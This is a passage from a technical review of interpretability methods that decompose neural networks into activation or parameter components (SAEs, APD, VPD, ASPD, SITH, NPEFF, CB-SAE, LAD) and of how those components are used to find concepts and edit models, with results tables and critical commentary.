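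Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass designs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With a dictionary of 1,000 directions, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level they tried, despite having about half as many parameters. With 10 directions allowed per image, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other designs levelled off. The directions it selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. The directions in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those in the other designs, but the ones it selected for any one image overlapped less.

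These results show better reconstruction of simple images, but in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, good reconstruction did not guarantee recovery. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that SAEs trained on similar datasets can produce entirely different dictionaries.

### Splitting the parameters into a sum

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It takes a trained network and its training inputs, and writes the network's parameters θ as a sum:

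θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component P has a value for every parameter that the method decomposes. Training adjusts the components toward three goals:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original parameters.
- Minimality: a few components are enough to reproduce the output for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the top few, runs the network with that sum as its parameters and trains the result to match the original output.
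- Simplicity: each component consists of matrices of low rank, which means that they read from and write to few directions.

The two ways of splitting the invented classifier's weight table fit it equally well, but they differ in minimality. For an image with stripes and no outline, the outline piece multiplies zero, so the classifier doesn't need it. If the pieces instead depend on the sum and the difference of the two activations, both contribute to that image, and the classifier needs both. Minimality therefore favours the split into outline and stripes, provided that enough images have one without the other, so the preferred split depends on the data as well as the weights.

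Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct components they could work out. One network compresses 40 input features into a layer of 10 activations, so the correct decomposition has 40 components. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but their weights were about 6% too small. Braun and colleagues point out that standard factorizations of the weight matrix could not have found all 40 components, because they find at most as many as the matrix's rank, which is 10 here. In another network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

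APD does not scale well. Each component takes as much memory as all the parameters being decomposed, and training was brittle, especially in the smallest network.

### Components that can go in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reduced memory use and made the test for unneeded components stricter. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, which they call "subcomponents" because several can together form a larger component. Each piece outputs the direction u, scaled by how much of the direction v is in its input. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns. The pieces and a remainder term, which training keeps small, sum exactly to the original matrix.

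A second network learns to predict how important each component is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 must be kept in full. Removing all or part of a component with importance 0 should leave the model's output nearly the same, and this must hold for every combination of unimportant components. Suppose one component raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both doesn't change that logit, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3, so VPD has to treat both as important.

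There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most. It measures this change as the KL divergence between the original output and the output after the removals. Two further penalties keep the number of important components low for each input and discourage components that are important for many inputs, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

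Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use, and an average of 205 of them (2.1%) had some importance at any one position. The table below gives the model's loss in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

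| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

By this measure, keeping only the important components undoes most of the training. The measure is harsh, though, because late training improves the loss very slowly. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure, 10% for an SAE with 16 million directions that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

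The "any combination" property also holds only in part. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160, when the output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but an engineer still can't assume that a component marked unimportant is safe to remove alongside any others.

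The evidence on feature splitting is more favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available components. Each run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 in use, counted slightly differently from the figure above. They also trained transcoders, sparse networks that learn to reproduce a layer's outputs from its inputs, and the number of directions these used grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD behaves differently because of its ablation rule. If it split one computation into many narrow copies, the copies it marked unimportant could all be switched on together, and their sum would spoil the output.

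### A hand-made edit with one component

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether such a component is useful for editing. They picked one that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit depends on the component responding differently to the two uses of a colon, because always following a colon with "o" would have damaged ordinary text.

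They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix, learned by ordinary training. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the emoticon's first character, with a penalty for changing the predictions on nearby tokens. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions on the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on the rest of the dataset more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both counts.

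Bushnaq and colleagues call the case cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components. They think such edits are most promising when labelled examples are scarce or when the edit itself should be understandable. The comparison also doesn't account for the decomposition's role in training the adapters. The researchers found the adapters' training examples by looking for places where the emoticon component was important.

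### Tying weight components to activations

VPD judges components mainly by the model's final output, which is a distant signal for a matrix deep inside a large network. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, learn from the output of the matrix itself. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also uses pieces of the form uvᵀ. For an input x to the matrix, it computes

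ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c, summed over the components c,

and trains ŷ to match the matrix's actual output. Each switch g_c is either 0 or 1. The switches come from an SAE-style encoder, which must also reconstruct the model's activations. Component c is therefore active exactly when feature c is present in the activations, and this ties each piece of the weights to something that the model represents.

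In return, ASPD drops VPD's losses on the parameters and on ablations, which had mixed or negative effects in tests by Cao and colleagues. ASPD's objective doesn't require the components to add up to the original weight matrix, only to reproduce what the matrix does to the data when most components are switched off.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models and compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder that they treat as a parameter decomposition. In the intruder test, a language model is given four examples on which a component is active and one from another component, and has to pick the odd one out, so guessing scores 0.2. In the editing test, they chose a target feature from a separately trained SAE and deleted the components of the weight matrix with the strongest estimated effect on that feature. They divided the change in the target feature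 by the change in other features. The last three columns show this ratio relative to that for randomly chosen components, so 1 is no better than chance.

| Model | Intruder, ASPD | Intruder, transcoder | Intruder, VPD | Edit, ASPD | Edit, transcoder | Edit, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
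| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD and the transcoder clearly beat VPD, but neither beats the other on all three models. VPD's scores come from runs by the developers of a competing method, on single matrices of much deeper models than the model it was built for. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction loss raised VPD's intruder scores by only 0.02 to 0.06, so the lack of this loss does not explain most of the gap.

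The edits were also much less precise than they appear in the comparison with random components. In the best case, on Qwen-3-8B, other features changed about 19 times as much as the target did. The ratio of target change to other change was 0.053 before Cao and colleagues divided it by the random baseline.

ASPD can cover a whole model if the model is small. Cao and colleagues applied it to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, which gave 442,368 components, and examined how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found an attention head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". Deleting two components from that head's weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern behind this behaviour. Other components were broader than the mechanism seemed to require. For example, one responded to any token after a name,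 not just the one after "John".

### Singular vectors in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues use a much simpler decomposition of the weights and apply it to an image model, CLIP. CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, and it can classify an image by finding the class name whose position is closest. Its image network contains attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. For each head, a value-output matrix determines what information the head moves. The method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), writes this matrix as

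W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. Each term takes the input's component along the direction u, multiplies it by a strength σ, called a singular value, and outputs the result along the direction v. Standard software computes the SVD directly from the weights, without training or a random starting point.

SITH then describes each writing direction as a combination of phrases from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts. It uses a form of matching pursuit that adds one phrase at a time and favours phrases similar to those it has already picked. One direction in the last layer was described with "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and other red things, and one in the layer before it with "late december", "winterwear" and similar phrases. Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, and it needs no labelled examples or activations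 from the user's task, but it does use the average position of a large set of images to make image directions comparable with text.

SVD has a structural limitation that parameter decomposition was designed to avoid. SVD's reading directions must be at right angles to one another, as must its writing directions, and there are at most 64 terms per head in this model. In the invented classifier, each term in the SVD of the weight table combines the outline and stripes activations, rather than giving each its own component. The strongest term reads roughly "outline minus stripes" and raises the horse score while lowering the tiger score. The other reads roughly "outline plus stripes" and mainly raises the zebra score. Deleting either term would change how the classifier uses both activations.

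SITH's terms nevertheless helped remove a spurious correlation, a link between a class and something irrelevant that happens to accompany it. Gentile and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on backgrounds that do not match their natural habitats. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate on a scale of 1 to 5 how closely the phrases for each of the 4,096 terms in the last four layers related to background or location. They then edited the weights by setting the singular value of every term rated 3 or higher to zero.

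| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random terms removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background terms removed (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random terms slightly lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy, so the gain comes from the choice of terms. TextSpan, an earlier method that interprets heads from their activations, already achieved most of that gain. Working within heads added 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group. These accuracies do not separate corrected predictions from newly broken ones. The edit relied on someone knowing in advance that the background was misleading the model.

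Other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues rescaled the singular values to favour concepts relevant to a classification task, which raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. They also suppressed terms related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, and tested whether the model returned the safe counterpart of an unsafe query among its top ten results. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a version trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% for text queries and 62.3% for image queries.

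### How the methods compare

The methods differ most in how directly a component leads to an edit and in the size of the networks they have been tried on.

| Method | Data needed | Does a component point to parameters? | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Images that the classifier assigns to one class | No | Image classifiers with 1,000 classes |
| SAE | Activations for many unlabelled inputs | No | GPT-4, one layer |
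| APD | Training inputs | Yes, to a value for every decomposed parameter | Toy networks with 50 neurons |
| VPD | Unlabelled text | Yes, to a piece of one weight matrix | 67 million parameters for a whole model; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with near-chance intruder scores |
| ASPD | Unlabelled text, 2 billion tokens in the main tests | Yes, to a piece of one weight matrix, though the pieces need not add up to it | Qwen-3-8B, one matrix; GPT-2 small, all 72 matrices |
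| SITH | A list of concepts and an average image position | Yes, to one term of an attention head's value-output matrix | CLIP ViT-L/14, last four layers |
| NPEFF | Unlabelled examples, with gradients for each | Yes, to a direction across the parameters, but not to which way to move along it | SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters |

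## Expanding a set of components to capture a chosen concept

Most of the methods described so far choose the components automatically, so a user interested in stripes has to search through hundreds or thousands of components and may find that none fits. The alternative is to add components for the chosen concept to an existing set.

### How NPEFF adds components

Component set expansion starts from a decomposition that Matena and Raffel have already learned on a broad set of examples. They collect the PEFs of the examples of interest, freeze the old pseudo-Fisher vectors, and fit some extra components on these examples alone. The fit minimizes

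‖Fᵢ − Σ Wᵢⱼ Hⱼ (old components) − Σ Wᵢⱼ Hⱼ (new components)‖², summed over the chosen examples.

If the old part stays fixed, the new components can lower the error only by matching what the old ones leave unexplained. Ideally this remainder would contain only what is special about the chosen examples, but in practice it also contains everything that the old components miss on all examples.

The fitting has two stages. In the first, Matena and Raffel update only the new directions, for 250 steps. In the second, they alternate between updating the new coefficients and the new directions for 1,000 steps. The old coefficients keep their values from the original decomposition throughout. Matena and Raffel found that starting from these values made the new components much more likely to be meaningful, presumably because badly set old coefficients leave errors that the new components compensate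 for. An optional third stage also updates the old coefficients, but they did not run it.

Matena and Raffel tried this on the BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They learned 64 extra components on only the examples the model got wrong, then fitted coefficients for a set that also included correct predictions. The new components did concentrate on errors. At least half of the top 16 examples were errors for 41% of the new components (about 26), compared with 4.3% of the original components (about 22 of 512). They report no comparison with 64 components fitted to the errors from scratch, so the case for freezing still rests on the argument above.

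The new components with many errors fell into three groups. Some captured a sound rule for examples that the dataset labels inconsistently, some a completely wrong rule, and others a flawed one. In the first case, the labels need correcting rather than the model. The expansion cannot distinguish these cases, because PEFs do not depend on the correct label and the only information about errors comes from the choice of examples. If the model applies a flawed rule that often gives the right answer, the new component will also have high coefficients on those correct predictions.

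### One case that works and one that goes wrong

Suppose a network has three parameters, one each for processing outlines, stripes and dry grass. The PEF of each photograph is a diagonal matrix with the entries below. The original decomposition contains one component, for outlines.

| Photograph | Outline | Stripes | Dry grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim zebra in a zoo | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dim zebra in dry grass | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
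| Lion in dry grass | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

An engineer who wants a component for stripes picks dim zebras photographed in zoos. The frozen component accounts for the 0.8 under outline, which leaves 0.6 under stripes. The new component therefore becomes the stripes direction, and the error falls to zero. Freezing is necessary here because a single component fitted from scratch would learn outlines again, since that leaves a squared error of only 0.36, compared with 0.64 for stripes.

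This case is easy because the two directions are at right angles. If they had a cosine similarity of 0.6, the old outline coefficient would already include part of the effect of stripes. With that coefficient held fixed, the new direction would be about 9 degrees from the true stripes direction. The optional third stage could correct this by letting the old coefficients shrink.

Now suppose all the engineer's zebras stand in dry grass. Subtracting the outline leaves 0.36 for stripes and 0.48 for grass. One new component reduces the error most by capturing the grass and not the stripes. Its top examples among the chosen photographs are still all dim zebras, so the engineer will probably name it "dim zebra" or "stripes". Editing along it would change how the network processes grass, which could have side effects on lions. Fitting coefficients to a broader set of images would reveal the mistake,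 because the lion would get a coefficient of 0.6 and the zoo zebra would get zero.

Adding a second new component does not by itself separate stripes from grass. The two always occur in the same proportion in these examples, so "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass" directions reproduce the remainder as exactly as separate stripes and grass directions would. If the examples also include a zoo zebra, whose remainder lies entirely along stripes, one component has to be stripes and the other then has to be grass.

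The same limit applies to sparse autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no method can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word is efficient until this person has to describe a tree on its own, which would take a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Only scenes that contain one without the other give this person a reason to separate the two concepts.

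NPEFF is somewhat less likely than activation-based methods to pick up properties that merely accompany the concept. Dry grass can affect a PEF only if the prediction is sensitive to the parameters that process it, but it can appear in an activation component just because the network represents it. Any accompanying property that NPEFF picks up therefore affects predictions, and may even cause the error.

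### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, December 2025) introduced CB-SAE, a method that also freezes old components and trains new ones, but lets the user specify the concepts in words. The name refers to concept bottleneck models (CBMs), classifiers that score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. A CBM covers exactly the concepts on its list, whereas an SAE finds concepts that nobody listed but may miss ones the user needs.

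To see how many concepts an SAE misses, Kulkarni and colleagues trained one with 65,536 directions on CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet photographs. They named the directions with CLIP-Dissect, which scores each phrase on a list by how well CLIP matches it to each image. It gives each direction the phrase whose scores across the images are most similar to the direction's responses. The researchers then counted how many phrases were assigned to at least one direction.

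| List of concepts | Phrases on the list | Share with a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, simple visual properties and objects | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM, for ImageNet classes | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER, for ImageNet classes | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

These figures probably overstate the gaps. Each direction gets only one name, so a phrase can count as missing because a near-synonym matched slightly better. Many common English words also don't describe anything visible. Even so, an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, with far more directions than phrases, had no direction for between 27% and 45% of the ImageNet concepts.

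Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each direction for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score is the direction's CLIP-Dissect similarity. To measure steerability, they fed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, set the direction's strength to a high value and asked for one word describing the image. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the direction's name. Only 19% of the directions were above average on both scores, and 36% were below average on both.

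CB-SAE then changes the autoencoder in three steps. Kulkarni and colleagues add the two scores for each direction, keep the best 30,000 directions and delete the rest. They take the user's list of concepts and remove those that a retained direction already covers. For each remaining concept they add one direction, with its own encoder and decoder weights, and train these weights while the retained directions stay frozen. The activations v are now described as

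v ≈ retained directions + D_cb · top5(E_cb(v − b)) + b,

where E_cb scores the new concepts, top5 keeps the five highest scores, D_cb holds the new directions, and b is a constant.

Nobody has to label images by hand, because CLIP does this. For each training image, it rates how well every concept phrase fits, and these ratings act as labels (pseudo-labels, since nobody has checked them). The training then alternates between three losses:

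- The reconstruction loss compares the description with the original activations. It updates both the encoder and the decoder, and makes up for what the deleted directions used to explain.
- The interpretability loss compares the encoder's concept scores with CLIP's ratings. It updates only the encoder.
- The steerability loss passes the reconstructed activations through the encoder again and compares the new scores with the same ratings. It updates only the decoder, since the decoder determines what happens to the activations when someone raises a concept.

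The last loss raised steerability by 2.9% and made little difference to interpretability.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains over the original autoencoder of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across LLaVA, a variant of LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP. The steerability average seems too high, because the 14.0% gain they give for the LLaVA variant is the sum of its two measured gains, 7.3% and 6.8%, instead of their average. Using the average lowers the overall steerability gain to about 12%, with individual gains ranging from 27.5% on LLaVA to 2.1% on UnCLIP.

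Scoring each group of directions separately on LLaVA shows where the gains come from. The first steerability column gives scores with all other directions set to zero, and the second gives scores with them held at their values for a white image.

| Directions | Interpretability | Steerability, others zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
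| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Retained and new (CB-SAE) | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deletion. The retained directions alone average 0.238 on interpretability, and adding the new ones raises the average only to 0.244. The new directions slightly lower average steerability. These small effects are unsurprising because, judging by the averages, there are only about 2,000 new directions next to 30,000 retained ones, and the retained ones had been selected for high scores. The new directions do cover concepts that the user would otherwise lack.

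The new directions may also be less interpretable than their high scores suggest. Kulkarni and colleagues trained them to agree with one CLIP model and scored them by their agreement with another, larger one, so the scores will not reveal errors that both models make in interpreting a phrase. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on CLIP-Dissect to assign the right concepts. Even a direction that matches its name may fail to control the output. Raising the new direction for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer", while raising the one for "mansion" worked as intended.

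AlignSAE, a concurrent method for text, also adds supervised concepts to an autoencoder. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, it leaves the existing directions in place and trains the supervised ones to be at right angles to them.

### Fixing the names before finding the components

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead finds directions before naming them. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features without labels, names each direction by comparing it with CLIP's text embeddings for a large vocabulary, and builds a concept bottleneck model from the named directions. The names can therefore only describe what the autoencoder happened to find.

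Language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, published in July 2026, fixes the names first. Like CRAFT, it approximates a classifier's activations by the product of two non-negative matrices, but it learns only one of them:

A ≈ SWᵀ.

Each row of A holds the classifier's activations at one position in one image. S records the strength of each named concept at that position and stays fixed during fitting. W holds one direction per concept in the classifier's activations.

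To construct S, Akash and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini, a language model, for 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. They remove phrases that contain the class name, are too general or nearly repeat one another. They then make copies of the image, each with a small red circle at a different point of a grid, typically 7 by 7, and fill S with the CLIP similarities between each copy and each phrase.

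Once W is known, LAD estimates the concept strengths for a new image from the classifier's activations alone. CLIP and the language model therefore determine which directions LAD looks for, but not how strongly the classifier activates them on a new image. The classifier's weights never change.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34 classifier. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important components, and deletion measures how much it degrades as they remove them. Higher scores are better for both. CRAFT, ICE and FACE find components without names, and FACE also trains them to preserve the classifier's outputs.

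| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with learned instead of fixed strengths | 0.942 | 0.507 |

LAD scores highest on insertion and FACE on deletion. Akash and colleagues attribute LAD's lower deletion score to its reliance on named concepts, since FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones with no clear meaning. Using more phrases raises LAD's deletion score, which reaches 0.953 with 50 phrases per class. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease occupy small regions, LAD has the best deletion score, at 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE.

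The last row of the table is the main evidence that the language part does more than supply names. Without the language part, the reconstruction still gives the same predictions, but the deletion score drops from 0.902 to 0.507. However, CRAFT scores 0.808 without any language, so unnamed components don't always score poorly on deletion. The comparison shows that fixed strengths help this particular factorization a great deal.

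Deletion also tests only whether a direction matters to the classifier, not whether its name is correct. Removing the "maple neck" direction may well affect the prediction "electric guitar" even if the direction stands for strings. As evidence for the names, Akash and colleagues give examples in which "maple neck" highlights the neck on several guitars, while FACE's leading component highlights a different part each time.

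Properties that occur together are also a problem here. A guitar's "maple neck" and "fretted scale" occupy almost the same place in every picture, so their columns in S will be nearly identical, and the fit cannot reliably divide the activations between them. The near-duplicate filter does not remove such pairs because it compares the phrases, not where they occur in the images.

### Examples, labels and words

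Examples are the most flexible way to specify a concept because the user does not have to know what the examples have in common. Component set expansion can work from a set of images that the classifier gets wrong. But the examples share many properties, and the new component will capture whichever one accounts for most of what the existing components leave unexplained. The user can guard against capturing the wrong property by choosing examples that vary in everything except the concept, but this requires some idea of what the concept is.

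If someone labels which photographs show stripes and which do not, a method can use the differences between the two groups to identify stripes, without including dry grass as long as it is equally common in both. Labeling takes more work, and a user who wants to handle a hundred concepts needs a hundred sets of labels.

Describing a concept in words takes by far the least effort and works even when the user has no pictures of it. The words then get their meaning from another model, and Akash and colleagues had to replace CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a medical version, for the retinal images. One of NPEFF's components for pairs of questions is described as "differs only in location", which would be hard to convey to a model that matches captions to images. Using words also does not separate a concept from the properties that accompany it. If CLIP associates stripes with savannah, its pseudo-labels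 will pass on that association.

### When the concept depends on other properties

Even perfect labels leave a difficulty when the concept itself depends on something else that the user wants to keep. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured its effect. They treat a representation x (a list of activations) as the product of two things, the concept c and everything else, u:

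x = f(u, c).

An encoder converts x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the label c. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between z and c. Since the label supplies the concept, z only has to encode the rest. To change the concept, one keeps z and gives the decoder a different label. In the ideal case where reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, this provably changes the concept and leaves u unchanged. The proof also assumes that u and c are independent and that u satisfies a mild condition.

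Real concepts rarely meet that assumption, so Simai and colleagues built artificial data in which they could break it gradually. In this data, u is three random numbers, and c is one of four classes that depend on a noisy score. The correlation between the score and the first number ranges from 0, where u and c are independent, to 1, where the first number fully determines the class. Because they wrote the function f themselves, they could compute the correct result of each change and compare it with the decoder's output.

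| Correlation | Error against the correct result | Error if nothing is changed | Classifier sees the new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error grows about 19-fold from the first row to the last, though it remains far below the error from doing nothing. The classifier in the last column, trained to predict the concept from x, indicates complete success in every row. A user who checks only whether the concept changed would therefore miss the damage to everything else.

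As the dependence grows, the code z loses information only about the first number. The second and third numbers, which are unrelated to the concept, remain almost fully recoverable from z at every level of dependence. The loss is unavoidable at a correlation of 1, because the first number then reveals the class, and a code that keeps it cannot hide the concept. Changing the concept is also harder at that point, since the training data contain no example with the original first number and the new class. It is like having to produce a zebra on a lawn after training only on zebras in dry grass.

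Simai and colleagues found the same problem in real text. They ran equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts through the language model Qwen2.5-7B and sorted the prompts into 20 topics. The topic alone predicted toxicity correctly 71.4% of the time, so removing every trace of toxicity would also have removed information about the topic. After they changed every representation to "non-toxic", a newly trained classifier still recovered the original label 77.1% of the time, down from 86.8%.

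### Are components the right tool for a known concept?

A user who can already name or label a concept might not need a component for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. They call a concept known if the user can specify it at the outset, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and unknown if the analysis has to find it, as when a researcher asks which properties of a headline predict clicks.

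Two large evaluations compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an SAE's directions did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even with few examples or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making a model's answers include a chosen concept.

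According to Peng and colleagues, a classifier built on an SAE starts at a disadvantage because the SAE's description of the activations contains less information than the activations themselves. They say prompting works well because developers have trained language models to follow instructions.

The second explanation does not apply to most image classifiers, which take no instructions. These classifiers can still be trained further, and further training also outperformed SAEs in that test. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, citing work by Arad and colleagues and by Cywiński and Deja. CB-SAE avoids one weakness of ordinary SAEs by training a direction for a concept that the autoencoder missed. But Kulkarni and colleagues compared it only with the original SAE, so their results do not show whether it beats prompting or further training.

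A better reply is that someone repairing a classifier often does not know the relevant concept. They know which predictions are wrong and want to find out what these have in common. Matena and Raffel started with a model's errors, fitted new components to them, and obtained the flawed rules as a result. This counts as discovery under Peng and colleagues' own definition. Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for finding spurious correlations in predictive models.

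On this view, researchers can use a component to identify the problem even if they correct it with another method, much as Bushnaq and colleagues used the emoticon component to obtain training examples for their adapters.

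## Turning a component into a change of the network's parameters

An NPEFF component is already a direction in parameter space, so an engineer who finds one that underlies a group of errors can move the network's parameters along it. Matena and Raffel call this step a guided perturbation. They designed it to test components by checking whether it disturbs the predictions that depend on one component without disturbing the others. To repair a classifier, the step must also move those predictions toward the correct class.

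### Choosing the direction

For a small parameter change δ, the KL relation and NPEFF's components together predict how far the prediction on example i will move:

KL ≈ ½ nᵢ Σ Wᵢⱼ (gⱼᵀδ)², summed over the components j,

where nᵢ is the norm of the example's PEF before scaling. To target component j, one needs a δ for which (gⱼᵀδ)² is large and (gₖᵀδ)² is small for every other component k.

The simplest choice is a step along gⱼ itself, in either direction, and Matena and Raffel found that this worked well. But gⱼ usually overlaps with other components, so the step disturbs those too. Orthogonal rejection reduces this problem by subtracting from gⱼ the part that lies along gₖ. If gₖ has length 1, the new direction is

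gⱼ − (gⱼᵀgₖ)gₖ.

It is at right angles to gₖ, so (gₖᵀδ)² becomes zero.

Matena and Raffel apply this only to components whose absolute cosine similarity with gⱼ is below a threshold, which was 0.35 in 2023 and is 0.5 in the 2026 revision. An invented network with three parameters shows why they leave out more similar components. It has a zebra component (1, 0, 0), a school bus component (0.3, 0.954, 0) and a tiger component (0.9, 0, 0.436). The zebra component has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bus component and 0.9 with the tiger component. The table gives (gᵀδ)² for steps of equal length, scaled so that a plain step along the zebra component scores 100 on that component.

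| Direction of the step | Zebras | School buses | Tigers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the zebra component | 100 | 9 | 81 |
| After removing the overlap with buses | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| After removing the overlap with buses and tigers | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the overlap with buses barely weakens the effect on zebras. Removing the overlap with tigers as well takes away most of that effect, because the zebra and tiger directions are nearly the same and only their small difference remains. In general, removing one component with cosine similarity c leaves 1 − c² of the original effect, which is 88% at 0.35, 75% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.9. An engineer could restore the full effect on zebras with a step about 2.3 times as long as the original, but a longer step also disturbs more of the processing that no component describes. With the threshold in place, the step keeps its strength but also disturbs tigers.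 Near-duplicates are likely in large decompositions, where broad components split into narrower ones.

In the revision, Matena and Raffel remove the overlaps with other components one at a time while the directions are still compressed, then reconstruct the result as a direction in the parameters. The result isn't guaranteed to be orthogonal to all of those components, because removing the overlap with one can bring back some overlap with an earlier one.

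### The diagonal version

For ResNet-50, NPEFF's diagonal version gives each component a non-negative sensitivity h for every parameter, but no direction. Matena and Raffel compare h with f, the parameter's average sensitivity over the whole dataset, and move the parameter by

s · d · λh / ((1 − λ)f + λh).

Here d is the largest allowed step, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and s is +1 or −1. Parameters that matter mainly to the component move furthest. For example, with λ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, a parameter with h = 9 and f = 1 moves by 0.009, while one with h = 1 and f = 9 moves by 0.001.

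The signs s need a separate rule because the diagonal formula predicts the same KL divergence for every combination of signs. Matena and Raffel intend each parameter to move in the direction that raises the KL divergence fastest on the component's top 128 images. But their formula, as written, gives zero for every parameter. It uses the slope, at the original parameters, of the KL divergence from the original predictions, and that slope is zero because the divergence is at its minimum there. Unless the code computes the slope at some other point, the signs come from rounding errors.

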